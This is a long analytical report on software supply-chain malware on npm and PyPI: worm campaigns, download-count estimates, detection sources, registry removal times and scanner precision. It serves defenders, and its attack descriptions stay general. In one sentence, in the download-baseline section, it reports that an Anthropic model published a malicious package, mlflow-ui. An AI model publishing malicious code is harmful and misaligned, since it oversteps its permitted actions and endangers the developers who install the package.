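PyPI recommends trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a project's own build pipeline and issues a short-lived token for each one, so there is no permanent password to steal. This helps against an attacker who tries to use a stolen token a month later, but much less against a worm, which can use one within seconds. Worms used such tokens in 2026.

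### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The first large npm worm of this kind was Shai-Hulud in September 2025, after which GitHub removed more than 500 packages. A second campaign, SHA1-Hulud, followed in November, and a third, Mini Shai-Hulud, in April 2026, according to the security company Snyk.

The number of packages involved is small compared with Sonatype's count of 171,740 malicious npm packages from self-replicating campaigns. Most of that total must come from something else, probably programs that register new packages in bulk. Bulk registration requires an account but no stolen credentials, and the new packages have no existing users.

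On 11 May 2026, the worm reached TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript packages for building websites. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*, which draws on TanStack's postmortem, reports 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. A registry that acts only after a person reads a report could not have stopped this first batch.

A week later, somebody published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, through a verified publisher's account. SANS Internet Storm Center cites press reports that tie this attack to credentials stolen in the TanStack wave. If the reports are right, this is an example of the delayed use that the simple condition leaves out, and the attack spread from npm to a different distribution channel.

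SANS attributes the attacks on TanStack, Nx Console, durabletask and the @antv packages on npm to the same operator. Several security companies say that by the end of that week, the worm's source code was on GitHub and other people were running modified copies. Later attacks that use similar code may therefore come from different people, so "Shai-Hulud" now works better as the name of a malware family than of a campaign.

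The family also reached PyPI. On 8 June, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases of pantheon-agents that could steal credentials and attempt to spread further. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-607* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, places the releases in the "Hades" wave.

### ChainDrop

On 4 August 2026, a week after npm began scanning packages before publication, a worm that researchers call ChainDrop broke out on the registry. Attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv and cacheable, which JavaScript programs use to store data for quick reuse. According to Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers published malicious versions of ten widely used packages.

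Expel's *ChainDrop* explains that the attackers put their code into the projects' main branches. The maintainer's pipelines then built the malicious versions and published them to npm with valid digital signatures. The agent-framework upload had looked suspicious because it bypassed the project's normal release process. Nobody could have spotted keyv's malicious release that way, because it came from the real pipeline.

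However, Datadog Security Labs identified a malicious change in keyv's source repository and saw the same account make similar changes to other projects a few minutes later. Watching the repositories of popular packages might therefore give defenders a head start of minutes, but only on attacks that go through those repositories.

After the first releases, the worm spread in the usual way. It stole npm identities from the machines that installed it, including identities that used trusted publishing, and republished every package those identities could access, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026). The code ran through an install script, which npm's new default would have blocked, so many machines evidently had older installers or had allowed scripts.

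Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages, belonging to at least 14 organisations, that were poisoned in under four hours. Starting from ten packages, that is one doubling about every 44 minutes, though the growth was probably far less smooth. The organisations had at most 32 poisoned packages each on average, so a few dozen stolen credentials, or fewer, could account for the entire outbreak. Revoking those credentials early might have limited the outbreak more than removing packages one at a time.

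### How many packages ChainDrop affected

Published counts of ChainDrop's reach range from a few hundred to more than 2,000. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports more than 400 packages. CSA Singapore, the government's cybersecurity agency, reports more than 1,300 in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026).

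The figures differ mostly because Unit 42 counts packages while the Singapore agency counts versions, and the worm often published several malicious versions of one package. The table lists the counts that report packages and versions separately. The figures from SafeDep and Aikido appear in The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026), and Integrity360 is another security company.

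| Count | Packages | Versions | Versions per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDep, verified on npm | 79 | 353 | 4.5 |
| SafeDep, wider monitoring | 353 | 442 | 1.3 |
| Likhith | 444 | 2,212 | 5.0 |
| Integrity360 | 452 | 2,251 | 5.0 |
| Aikido | 868 | 1,381 | 1.6 |

The Singapore agency's figure probably comes from Aikido's count of 1,381 versions or a similar one. Chainguard's "over 2,200" matches the version counts from Likhith and Integrity360.

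Aikido still counted about twice as many packages as Likhith. The worm was spreading during the counts, so a later count should include more packages, but it should also include at least as many versions, and Aikido counted 831 fewer. Timing can't fully explain the difference, so the two companies must have disagreed about which packages belonged to the attack or which versions were malicious. The Hacker News could not reproduce either Aikido's total or SafeDep's wider one from a complete public list. SafeDep's figures include 353 both as a number of versions and as a number of packages, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

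The best estimate of ChainDrop's size is somewhat over 400 packages. Likhith, Integrity360, Unit 42 and OSV all give figures in that range, but they may have shared data, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. SafeDep's 79 verified packages are a safe minimum. GitHub counted more than 500 packages for the original Shai-Hulud, so ChainDrop was about the same size as its predecessor by package count. Comparing 500 with 1,300 would wrongly make ChainDrop look more than twice as large.

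## What download counts show about victims

The number of packages that a worm poisons shows how far it spread through a registry, but not how many computers ran its code. Most accounts of an attack use download counts to estimate that. These counts include many downloads by machines that were never at risk and leave out some people who were at risk.

### What a download is

npm counts a download every time its servers successfully send out a package's archive, according to its 2014 post *numeric precision matters*. PyPI similarly logs each file it sends, recording the time, the version and the program that requested it in a database that anyone can query. PyPI doesn't show download totals on its pages, partly because they are highly inaccurate, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*.

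A downloaded package is installed only if an installer unpacks it into a project. Mirrors may only store a copy, and scanners may only read the code. Even after an install, the malicious code doesn't always run. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* compares the two malicious versions of LiteLLM from March 2026. The malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, but the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, which many users never use. About 31% of the downloads FutureSearch counted were of 1.82.7, and many of those probably did no damage.

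Harm is even harder to infer from download counts. Malicious code may run on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing, or harm people who never installed it. In September 2025, attackers hijacked chalk, debug and other popular npm packages to steal cryptocurrency. The security company Wiz estimated that the malicious versions, which were online for about two hours, reached one in ten cloud environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Code Reached 10% of Cloud Environments*. If a company had built its website with one of these versions, the people at risk were the site's visitors, whom npm's download counts do not include.

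### What inflates the counts

Mirrors and scanners download every new version, even if nobody uses it. Automated builds add far more downloads, because many run on disposable machines that start with no packages saved from earlier builds.

Scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning package, gets about 100 million downloads a month, while its website has 1.2 million visitors, according to *PyPI in the face*, a 2025 talk by Estève. Not every user visits the website, but hardly anyone would download the same package eighty times a month by hand. Over half of the downloads came from machines running Amazon Linux, an operating system mostly found on Amazon's cloud servers.

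Researchers can filter out only some automated downloads. PyPI Stats, a website that publishes download figures, excludes four known mirroring programs. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a study of whether signs of popularity lead people to download a package, also excludes known bots and calls the remaining downloads human. But those include downloads by build servers, which use the same installer as people, and PyPI Stats has no easy way to separate the two. PyPI's log has a field for automated builds, but it marks only 10–15% of scikit-learn's downloads, which seems too low given the share from Amazon's servers.

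Some people inflate download counts on purpose, because developers often treat popularity as a sign of safety. In 2021, a researcher generated nearly a million downloads in a week for an unused npm package by repeatedly requesting its archive. Attackers have since found an easier method, which the security company Tenable calls download pumping. They publish many versions and let the mirrors and scanners fetch each one. According to Tenable, as cited by ReversingLabs, the publishers of the malicious npm package ambar-src uploaded more than 700 versions, 428 of them in the first two hours. The package passed 50,000 downloads in three days.

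### What hides victims

Installers keep a copy of what they download, so a second install on the same machine usually doesn't add to the download count. Each machine still has to download a new malicious version at least once, so the uncounted installs are repeats, not new victims.

Company caches are a bigger problem. Many companies run a server that fetches a package from the registry once and then passes it to everyone in the company. An attack that reaches a thousand developers this way can appear in PyPI's log as a single download. Two of the four programs that PyPI Stats leaves out, Artifactory and devpi, can act as these caches, so a filter meant to remove automated downloads can also remove the only record of a company's exposure. PyPI Stats suggests that, overall, mirrors hide some users of common packages and inflate the counts of rare ones.

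Public mirrors that still hold copies of deleted packages don't report their downloads to PyPI, so PyPI's download log can't show how many people installed those copies. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that researchers found over 1,000 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors in 2024, one of which had more than 600 downloads from mirrors.

### What a package gets from machines alone

According to *npx Confusion* (Eriksen, 2026), scanners and mirrors download each new npm version 60 to 100 times. Eriksen works for Aikido, which runs its own npm mirror. Tenable puts the figure at 100 to 150. The ambar-src attack had 50,000 downloads over 700 versions, or about 71 each, which fits the lower range better. Scanners and mirrors alone could account for that total.

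Mirrors and scanners also download packages, so a malicious npm package with one version and 80 downloads may have had no victims. The AWS credential stealer that Toda and Mori describe, however, had 37,100 downloads on PyPI. If mirrors and scanners download each version about as often on PyPI as on npm, the package would have needed several hundred versions for them to account for every download.

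PyPI's baseline is less certain. Estève broke down the downloads of skore, then a new package, by the program that requested them. In March 2025, the two main installers, pip and uv, made 29% of its 2,214 downloads, and the largest single source was bandersnatch, a mirroring program. By June, pip and uv made 72% of 3,670 downloads. Most of a new package's early downloads can come from programs other than installers, and the share from those programs falls as people start to use the package. Even a count of pip downloads alone can be off by a few. Hakan (2026) points out in *Edition 14* that the public log shows 19 pip downloads of mlflow-ui, a malicious package that an Anthropic model published in July 2026, while Anthropic reported 15.

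In an earlier study, Zhou and colleagues reported that most releases in their groups of malicious packages had no downloads or just one, far below the baseline expected from automated downloads alone. Their figures may exclude downloads by mirrors, or the registries may have removed the packages before bots downloaded them.

Baseline downloads are a tiny share of the count for a hijacked release of a popular package. FutureSearch counted 32,464 downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.8, and pip and uv made all but 421 of them.

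### Estimating installs of a hijacked release

When nobody has published a count for a malicious version, a rough estimate is still possible:

installs ≈ normal download rate × exposure window × share of installs that take the newest version

Assuming that every install took the newest version gives an upper bound on malicious installs. agent-framework gets about 190,000 downloads a month, or 264 an hour, and its two malicious versions were available for a combined 39 minutes, so the upper bound is about 170 installs. With Aikido's longer window of 45 minutes, it would be about 200.

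Apidog (2026), a software company's blog, puts axios downloads at 83 million a week, or 494,000 an hour. The exposure window was about three hours, so the upper bound is about 1.5 million installs. Most other sources put the normal rate at around 100 million a week, which would raise the bound to about 1.8 million.

Both figures are upper bounds only if the attack came at an hour with average download traffic. The agent-framework versions appeared on a Tuesday afternoon in the United States, when the true download rate was probably above the monthly average. The axios hijack came just after midnight UTC, when most of Europe was asleep, so its true rate may have been below average.

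The remaining factor, the share of installs that take the newest version, can be well below one because many builds use lockfiles or pin old versions. The most downloaded release of scikit-learn in 2025 was published on December 25, 2021.

LiteLLM is the best case for measuring the share of a package's downloads that are malicious during an attack, because its malicious downloads are known. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes. Safety's *PyPI package with 3.6m daily downloads is compromised* gives LiteLLM's normal rate as 3.6 million downloads a day, or 2,500 a minute. At that rate, all versions together would have had 115,000 downloads in those 46 minutes, so the malicious share was about 41%.

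FutureSearch also says that PyPI quarantined the package after those 46 minutes, but PyPI reports that it took 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI should know when it acted, and it counted over 119,000 malicious downloads, far too many for the shorter window. FutureSearch's download count is probably accurate for the first 46 minutes. At the normal rate, the package would have had 380,000 downloads over PyPI's full window, so the malicious downloads come to about 31% of the normal number.

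Both shares are far below FutureSearch's 88% figure for packages whose stated requirements allowed the malicious versions. Lockfiles probably explain much of the gap. FutureSearch found that downloads of safe versions came disproportionately from uv, which it attributes to lockfiles.

The table applies LiteLLM's shares to the other two attacks. This is a guess because those packages have different users, particularly axios, which is on another registry.

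| Hijacked release | Upper bound | If 31–41% took the newest version |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework | about 170 | about 50–70 |
| axios | about 1.5 million | about 470,000–620,000 |

Joshua Wright of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, estimated about 600,000 malicious axios downloads, CyberScoop reported. This is within the table's range, but Wright may have used similar arithmetic. The public npm data can't be used to check the estimate because it doesn't list the malicious versions, according to The Stack.

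Downloads of agent-framework by scanners and mirrors may have outnumbered real installs. At npm's baseline rate, two new versions would get 120 to 200 automated downloads, so the raw count for the attack could be several times the number of projects that installed those versions.

### Infections that somebody observed

The security company Huntress saw at least 135 of the computers it monitors for customers contact the axios attacker's server. The first infection came 89 seconds after the malicious version appeared. Huntress thinks build systems and developers' machines with open version ranges explain the speed.

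The 135 machines are a minimum because Huntress sees only its own customers. Its software may also miss many disposable build machines, which exist for only minutes and probably make a large share of axios downloads. The gap between 135 and 600,000 therefore doesn't show that the download estimate is wrong.

Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports finding axios in about 80% of cloud and code environments and seeing the malicious code run in 3% of affected ones. An environment can contain many machines, so these percentages can't be converted into a number of infections. But if "affected" means that the environment used axios, the code did not run in the great majority of affected environments.

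A 3% share of environments and a 30–40% share of downloads can both be right, because an organisation that rebuilds its software hundreds of times a day contributes hundreds of downloads, and many others may have installed nothing during those three hours. The 600,000 downloads could therefore come from a much smaller number of organisations. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 pip downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.8 as a separate environment where the code ran. That may be roughly true of temporary build environments, but 23,142 would greatly overstate the number of victims, since many of those environments could hold the same company's credentials.

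### How downloads are spread across malicious packages

Most malicious packages get few downloads, and a handful get nearly all of them. Guo and colleagues examined how often 861 malicious PyPI files were downloaded between release and discovery. They found that 61% had 100 or fewer downloads, which might all have come from mirrors and scanners. Only 6% had more than 1,000.

The package request, whose name is one letter short of the widely used Python package requests, had 6,061,233 downloads before anyone discovered it. It alone adds about 7,000 downloads to the average across all 861 files, while the median is at most 100. Similarly, function-flag accounts for most of the MALFEX campaign's downloads.

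Downloads of legitimate packages are just as uneven. In February 2020, about 93% of packages on npm and on PyPI got fewer than 350 downloads a week, while 0.6% of those on npm got more than 100,000, according to *SpellBound* (2020), so an attacker who hijacks a package at random will probably reach very few people.

Eriksen's experiment shows how hard it is to predict which new package names will attract victims. Some instructions tell people to run a command with npx, which downloads an npm package and runs it at once. Eriksen looked for commands like this that used unregistered package names, then registered 128 of the names as harmless placeholders. The placeholders had 121,539 downloads in about seven months, and three of them accounted for 79%. The most popular, openapi-generator-cli, had 48,356 downloads, although only 23 npm packages mentioned it. The name git-scripts-pre-push appeared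 in 126 packages but had 93 downloads, about as many as scanners alone would produce.

The concentration is partly due to timing, since Eriksen registered 14 of the names in July 2025 and the rest in January 2026. Eriksen also writes that the weekly peak would have meant about 4,000 compromised machines if the packages had been malicious. That figure is too high if some of the downloads came from build servers running the same command every day.

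## Who finds malicious packages and how registries remove them

How many people install a malicious package depends on who notices it and how soon the registry finds out. GitHub finds many malicious packages on npm with its own scanner. PyPI has far fewer staff and relies mainly on outsiders, including security companies, academic groups, and the maintainers and users of hijacked packages.

### Who does the looking

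Security companies examine new packages around the clock because they sell protection against malicious ones. Amazon, one of the largest, sells Amazon Inspector through its cloud division, AWS. Inspector checks customers' software for security problems, and its research team searches npm and PyPI for malicious packages. Programs sort the packages first, and analysts review the results. Amazon warns customers who use a malicious package and sends its findings to a public database. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research*, the team had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm and 12 on PyPI by 13 May 2026.

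Academic groups usually scan for a few weeks to test a new detector, as the *MalGuard* researchers did. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, in which the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day. Over a year that would be about 900, close to the 891 that the security company ReversingLabs detected on PyPI in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). A research tool seems able to find about as many malicious packages as a commercial one, but registries need scanning that continues after a study ends.

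Maintainers and users mostly catch hijacked releases, as they did with axios and LiteLLM. The people around Nx Console identified the extension's malicious version within 11 minutes, according to a guest post by Twinkle, an AI agent, on security researcher Matt Suiche's blog.

Foundations mainly collect reports of malicious packages that others find. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) started a public database of these packages in 2023 with over 15,000 reports. Companies and researchers add to it, and each entry includes the source of the report.

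### What the public databases show

OSV, the public database that also covers accidental security flaws, includes these reports. In May 2026 Twinkle downloaded OSV's entries for npm and PyPI and searched them for words such as "malicious" and "backdoor". About 214,000 of the 219,000 npm entries and about 12,000 of the 20,000 PyPI entries matched, about 226,000 in total. The PyPI figure may be too high, because a keyword search can also match an ordinary flaw whose description mentions a malicious website. The total looks about right, though, since the vulnerability search engine Vulners lists 225,893 entries from OpenSSF's database.

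The 188,538 packages Amazon found would be about 88% of the npm entries, but most came from one 2025 campaign that flooded npm with more than 150,000 packages for token farming, which means publishing packages to collect cryptocurrency rewards. These packages may not harm the people who install them, so it is debatable whether to count them as malicious. Without them, Amazon's share falls to about 60%. In April 2026, a more ordinary month, Amazon identified 619 malicious npm packages.

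Other collections point to other finders. *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the *IntelliRadar* paper, gathered reports on 20,692 malicious npm and PyPI packages from 21 sources. GitHub's advisories (public warnings about particular packages) supplied 80.2% of the information on npm, and the security company Phylum supplied 89% of that on PyPI. Phylum was also the largest source of Zhou and colleagues' 23,425 packages, but GitHub supplied less than 1%. Companies supplied 61% of that dataset and academic collections nearly all the rest. The academic share is weak evidence of who found the packages, because academic collections often include packages that companies had already reported.

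More than half of the new npm reports that reach OpenSSF's database each month began as GitHub advisories, according to the most recent figure, from GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*.

| Reports counted | Registry | Largest source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,692 packages, up to 2024 | npm | GitHub | 80% |
| The same collection | PyPI | Phylum | 89% |
| 23,425 packages, up to 2024 | Ten ecosystems | Phylum | 31% |
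| OSV entries, May 2026 | npm | Amazon | 88%, or about 60% without token farming |
| New OpenSSF entries each month | npm | GitHub | More than half |

Security companies' own totals are hard to compare. ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 malicious packages in 2025, while Sonatype found more than 454,600, according to SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*. Token farming probably explains part of the gap, since Sonatype's total includes over 150,000 packages that one account published within days.

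### Why credit is hard to assign

OpenSSF merges reports of the same malicious package into one entry, so an entry can name several sources. For example, OSV's (2026) record for a malicious npm package from June names both Amazon and GitHub. Merged entries show who reported a package but not who noticed it first.

GitHub's share is particularly hard to interpret. When someone outside the company reports a package and staff confirm it is malicious, npm removes it and publishes its own advisory. The advisory can then be listed in the database as GitHub's, even if a user or a rival scanner reported the package. GitHub detects many packages itself, but the public entries don't separate those from the ones it only confirmed.

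Scanners that watch the same new releases also tend to find a package at nearly the same time. PyPI noticed this in 2023, when several researchers would email separate reports of the same package and staff answered each one. The first company to publish an article often gets the public credit, although the registry may have acted on someone else's report.

Database dates can also make detection look slower than it was. A Phylum employee reported the malicious PyPI package colorwed on Twitter the day it was uploaded in November 2022 (Guo, Liu and colleagues give December, but the first reports are from November). JFrog, another security company, reported it on 24 November. Sonatype followed on 15 December, and the security company Snyk added it to its database on 21 December. Detection took less than a day, but it would appear to have taken four weeks if measured by Snyk's date.

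### Relying on companies that sell security

PyPI has too few staff to examine every upload. Its safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, has only a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters to help him, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. His job depends on donations. AWS and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, provided the original money (PyPI, 2024), and Alpha-Omega, a fund for open source security, now supports the work.

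Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories*, which draws on interviews with PyPI administrators and contributors, concludes that leaving the scanning to outsiders often suits everyone involved. Scanners raise too many false alarms for a registry to act on them automatically. An outside company can review its own alerts and report only the convincing ones, which saves the registry's staff most of the work. The company gets data for its paid product and something to write about.

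Relying on security companies has drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues complain that these companies treat malicious packages as assets, publishing the names but not the code, which makes their findings harder to check. Companies also choose which registries to watch. All 12 of Amazon's PyPI finds date from the week of 11 May 2026, so Amazon, one of the biggest finders on npm, had apparently reported nothing from PyPI until then. Companies can just as easily stop watching a registry. If Phylum really supplied 89% of the reports on PyPI packages in 2024, its departure that year could have left a large gap in reporting.

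The usual reply is that many companies scan the same packages, so another would soon notice what one had missed. Guo, Liu and colleagues provide some support for this. Six of their 21 sources covered all the reports, so the other 15 added nothing unique. But Zhou and colleagues found that 80% of packages appeared in only one source, which seems to be evidence against it.

However, both studies rely on what companies published, and a company has little reason to write up a package that a competitor has already reported and the registry has removed. Its scanner may have caught many more packages than its articles mention. If so, losing one company would mostly slow detection, at least for packages that several scanners can recognise. Testing this would require companies to share the times of all their detections, including those they never reported.

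npm is less exposed because GitHub scans every version itself. OpenSourceMalware isn't impressed by that scanner. It points out that the flood of 150,000 packages and the Shai-Hulud worms all got onto a registry that was already scanning everything. It also says that thousands of packages which credible researchers have reported are still on npm. It gives no list, so this is hard to check, though the slow response to function-flag fits the claim.

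### From report to removal on PyPI

Until 2024, people reported malicious packages to PyPI by email, and the four administrators shared one inbox. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) counts 1,303 email threads between early March and mid-August 2023, about eight a day, though some were not about malware. Reports that arrived at night often waited until an administrator woke up, and responses were slower still on weekends and holidays.

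In March 2024 PyPI added a "Report project as malware" button to every project's page. Any logged-in user can use it but must give a reason and a link to the suspicious code. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) also describes a new way for selected researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, to submit reports directly from their own software.

An administrator then inspects the package and decides what to do. For years the main option was to delete the whole project, which was almost impossible to undo. Since August 2024, administrators have been able to quarantine a project instead. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that this hides the project from the index that installers use and prevents its owner from changing it. An administrator can later delete or restore the project. Fiedler kept the controls simple enough to use from a phone, since administrators often deal with reports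 at night or on holiday.

PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects by the end of 2024 and restored one. Its owner had broken PyPI's rules by obfuscating the code, and fixed this after PyPI contacted them. Mistakes were evidently rare, but a person had looked at each project before quarantining it.

Automatic quarantine takes effect without a PyPI administrator reviewing the reports first. In Fiedler's 2024 proposal, two reports from Observers would trigger it, or one from an Observer and one from an ordinary user. Reports from ordinary users alone could never trigger it, which would stop somebody with many accounts from taking a rival's project offline. The system was running by the time of the Telnyx attack in March 2026. PyPI's report on that attack doesn't give the threshold, so the 2024 numbers may have changed.

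PyPI designed quarantine for whole projects because most malicious projects have a single release. When an attacker hijacks an established package, quarantine blocks the good releases along with the bad one. It should also block new uploads, but the agent-framework attacker made a second upload. PyPI may have removed only the bad release in that case, as Endor Labs' account suggests, or it may have added a way to quarantine single releases since 2024.

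In August 2025, PyPI began adding each project's status, such as whether it is quarantined, to the data that installers and mirrors request, so that they can warn their users (PyPI, 2025).

### How long PyPI takes

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It says it handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and that the most complex cases took up to four days.

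These times start when a report arrives, so they exclude the period before anyone noticed the package. Each measurement also covers one report, and several reports can concern the same package.

Response times have improved more for the quick cases than for the slow ones. Gooding (2024), in *PyPI Slashes Malware Response Time*, already gave the share resolved within 24 hours as 90%. In 2023, most responses took less than about eight hours, whereas two thirds now take less than four. (The 2023 figure measures the time between the first and last emails in a thread, so the comparison is rough.)

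Four hours is a good response time for a little-known package but too slow for a popular one. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and that 40–50% of them are of the newest version. A malicious release that stayed up for four hours after the first report would be installed another 160,000 to 200,000 times. PyPI acted in less than four hours on both LiteLLM and Telnyx.

### From report to removal on npm

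npm's package pages also have a link for reporting malware, which asks for the reporter's name and email address. Staff confirm the report, remove the package, publish an advisory and put a security placeholder in the package's place. A placeholder is an empty package that keeps the name occupied. Staff also decide whether to ban the account.

npm says in its security policy that it will review reports on the next business day and that its staff are generally offline on most US holidays, although off-hours support staff can alert a security contact. In practice npm can be much faster, as it was with axios.

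Since July 2026, GitHub has made many of these decisions before anyone can install the package. GitHub says it may send the publisher of a blocked package a notice with the option to appeal, and may also act against the publisher's account. OpenSourceMalware argues that staff, who used to confirm every detection, can't review hundreds a day within the new five-minute delay, so the blocking must now be automatic.

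That doesn't quite follow, because five minutes is the typical delay for all packages, and a few hundred suspicious ones could wait hours for a reviewer without changing it. The announcement provides for manual review, but it is unclear from the announcement whether a person also confirms outright blocks.

npm publishes an advisory for each malicious package it confirms, but it has no public counterpart to PyPI's yearly handling times. OpenSourceMalware searched GitHub's announcements for the scanner's catch rate, its false-positive rate and the time an appeal takes, and found none of them. It also wants regular reports on what npm has blocked. Without such figures, outsiders can judge npm's speed only from individual attacks.

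Some of npm's wrong decisions have become public because they affected many people. In January 2018, npm mistakenly removed the user floatdrop and blocked all of that user's packages after a spam package copied the introductory text of one of them. Widely used packages such as require-from-string became unavailable. npm soon fixed the problem, but the incident exposed a weakness that attackers could have used to insert malicious code into other people's projects, according to InfoQ's *Last Npm Incident Uncovers Security Vulnerability* (2018).

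In a smaller mistake in June 2026, several harmless packages with one-character names appeared on npm as security placeholders. Their code had not changed, but developers and security tools treat the placeholder label as a strong warning (Socket, 2026). npm had corrected the labels by the evening of 9 June.

### What remains after a removal

A registry can't recall existing copies of a package it has removed. Guo, Liu and colleagues found downloads of the malicious package colorwed from PyPI mirrors as late as October 2023, about eleven months after its discovery.

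Malicious packages can also be copied to another registry. In November 2025, mvnpm, a tool that converts npm packages for Java programmers, automatically republished a malicious version of posthog-node on Maven Central, the main Java registry. npm's staff had no control over that copy. Xygeni reports that Maven Central removed it on 25 November.

PyPI also keeps the files of deleted packages on its own servers. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), by Kamil Mankowski of CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency team, describes an experiment on PyPI's test site. Mankowski published a harmless package, made a project depend on it and had the installer uv create a lockfile, then deleted the package. Installing it by name failed, but installing from the lockfile still worked because uv's lockfile records a direct link to each file, and the link still led to the file. Of the four Python installers Mankowski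 tested, only uv behaved this way.

A lockfile usually protects a project from new malicious releases, but it could also keep an old one installable after PyPI had removed it. Mankowski found little sign that this happens often, because most of the removed packages checked had only a few downloads each, from web browsers and mirroring programs.

PyPI might hesitate to erase files because projects may still depend on them. The author of umap, a legitimate package, had deleted it, but people still downloaded its last legitimate version more than 1,000 times in the first ten weeks of 2026, mainly through uv lockfiles, and their projects would have broken without it. Mankowski suggests keeping malicious files separately for researchers, somewhere that ordinary installers don't reach.

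PyPI routinely blocks the name of a project it removes as malicious, but when an owner deletes a project, anybody can register the name again. After umap's author deleted the project, somebody registered its name in an apparent hijack attempt. Projects with an existing lockfile kept getting the original file, but a developer who regenerated the lockfile while the impostor's package was available could have got that instead. Owners can prevent this by archiving a project instead of deleting it, which lets them keep the name.

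Computers that have already installed a malicious package stay infected after the registry removes it. According to OSV's entry for the June package, uninstalling it may not be enough either, since an attacker with full control could have left other software behind. The public databases help people find out whether they were affected. GitHub's Dependabot checks a project's dependencies against known malicious packages, including old entries, and alerts the owners if they have turned this feature on.

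GitHub publishes these malware advisories without a person reading each one, because it considers a review queue too slow when a package is stealing credentials. A false report could therefore raise alarms about a harmless package in many projects at once. To limit the damage, GitHub stops the whole import from OpenSSF if a batch exceeds a set size, and staff can withdraw an entire batch in one step. OpenSSF keeps a separate folder for reports that turned out to be wrong.

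## How scanners decide and how often they err

Every automatic scanner makes mistakes, because harmless and malicious packages do many of the same things. For example, build tools and credential stealers both run commands on the machine that installs them. A scanner can use the code to determine what a package can do, but it has to infer what the publisher intended. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the gap between capability and intent.

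A scanner that flags every package able to run commands will catch nearly all the malicious ones, along with thousands of harmless ones. A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious packages it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages it flags. Many scanners give each package a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malicious packages through.

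### Four ways to examine a package

The method that takes the least computing is to read only a package's metadata, such as its name, description and release history. A scanner can compare a new name with popular ones to find typosquats, for example. npm packages also declare their install scripts in a settings file, and these scripts are a strong hint of malware. Of the malicious versions that Guo and colleagues collected, 72% abused one, while only 2.2% of all npm packages have one. But if 2.2% of npm's daily releases had install scripts, a scanner that flagged them all would flag more than 600 packages a day, most of them harmless. Metadata checks also tend to miss hijacked releases, which inherit a real package's name and history.

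Static analysis means reading code without running it. The simplest version compares files with known malicious ones, which is very accurate but misses anything new. Other tools search for suspicious patterns. Microsoft's OSSGadget checks a package for 133 patterns in about eight seconds, but raises false alarms when the documentation merely mentions a download command. GuardDog, from the monitoring company Datadog, also checks whether information from the user's machine ends up in a network request. It scans a package in 2.55 seconds, or about 1,400 an hour, so a single server could just about keep up with npm's roughly 1,275 releases an hour.

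Machine-learning models also analyze code without running it. They count features, such as calls to sensitive functions, and compare the counts with those of past packages. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* takes a fraction of a second per package.

Static analysis tends to miss code that a publisher has disguised, or that a package downloads only after installation. *One Detector Fits All* reports that automatically disguising known malicious packages cut its best model's detection rate from 95% to 24%. Training the model on disguised examples brought the rate back up to 87%. Most attackers reuse known behaviour, though, and many don't hide it. On live PyPI uploads, the extra training made little difference because only about a quarter of the malicious packages found there used these kinds of disguise.

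Dynamic analysis means running a package on an isolated machine and recording what it does. Disguising the code helps an attacker less here, because the code eventually has to act. One such tool, Packj, takes about 18 seconds per package. Dynamic analysis misses anything that doesn't happen during the run, and OpenSourceMalware doubts that npm can run packages for long enough within its usual five-minute delay. Running unknown code can also compromise the scanner if the isolation fails.

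The newest and slowest method is to have a language model read the code and judge whether it fits the package's stated purpose. SocketAI, one of the tools Guo and colleagues tested, takes 146 seconds per package. Language models can misread or invent details, and some tools that use them read only part of a large package to save time.

### Why so many alarms are false

The 37-day trial in *One Detector Fits All* covered about 2,485 PyPI releases a day. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, the model raised 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 correct ones a day. About 53% of its alarms were therefore correct, although it wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless release in a thousand.

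The share of flagged packages that really are malicious is a scanner's precision. It depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-positive rate *f* and the share of uploads that are malicious, *m*:

precision = (*d* × *m*) ÷ (*d* × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*))

In this test, the model caught 42.6% of malicious releases (*d*) and wrongly flagged 0.088% of harmless ones (*f*), and 0.235% of all releases were malicious (*m*). Of every 100,000 releases, 235 would be malicious, and the model would catch 100 of them. It would also flag 88 of the 99,765 harmless releases, so 100 of its 188 alarms would be correct. There are almost as many false alarms as correct ones because harmless releases outnumber malicious ones by more than 400 to one.

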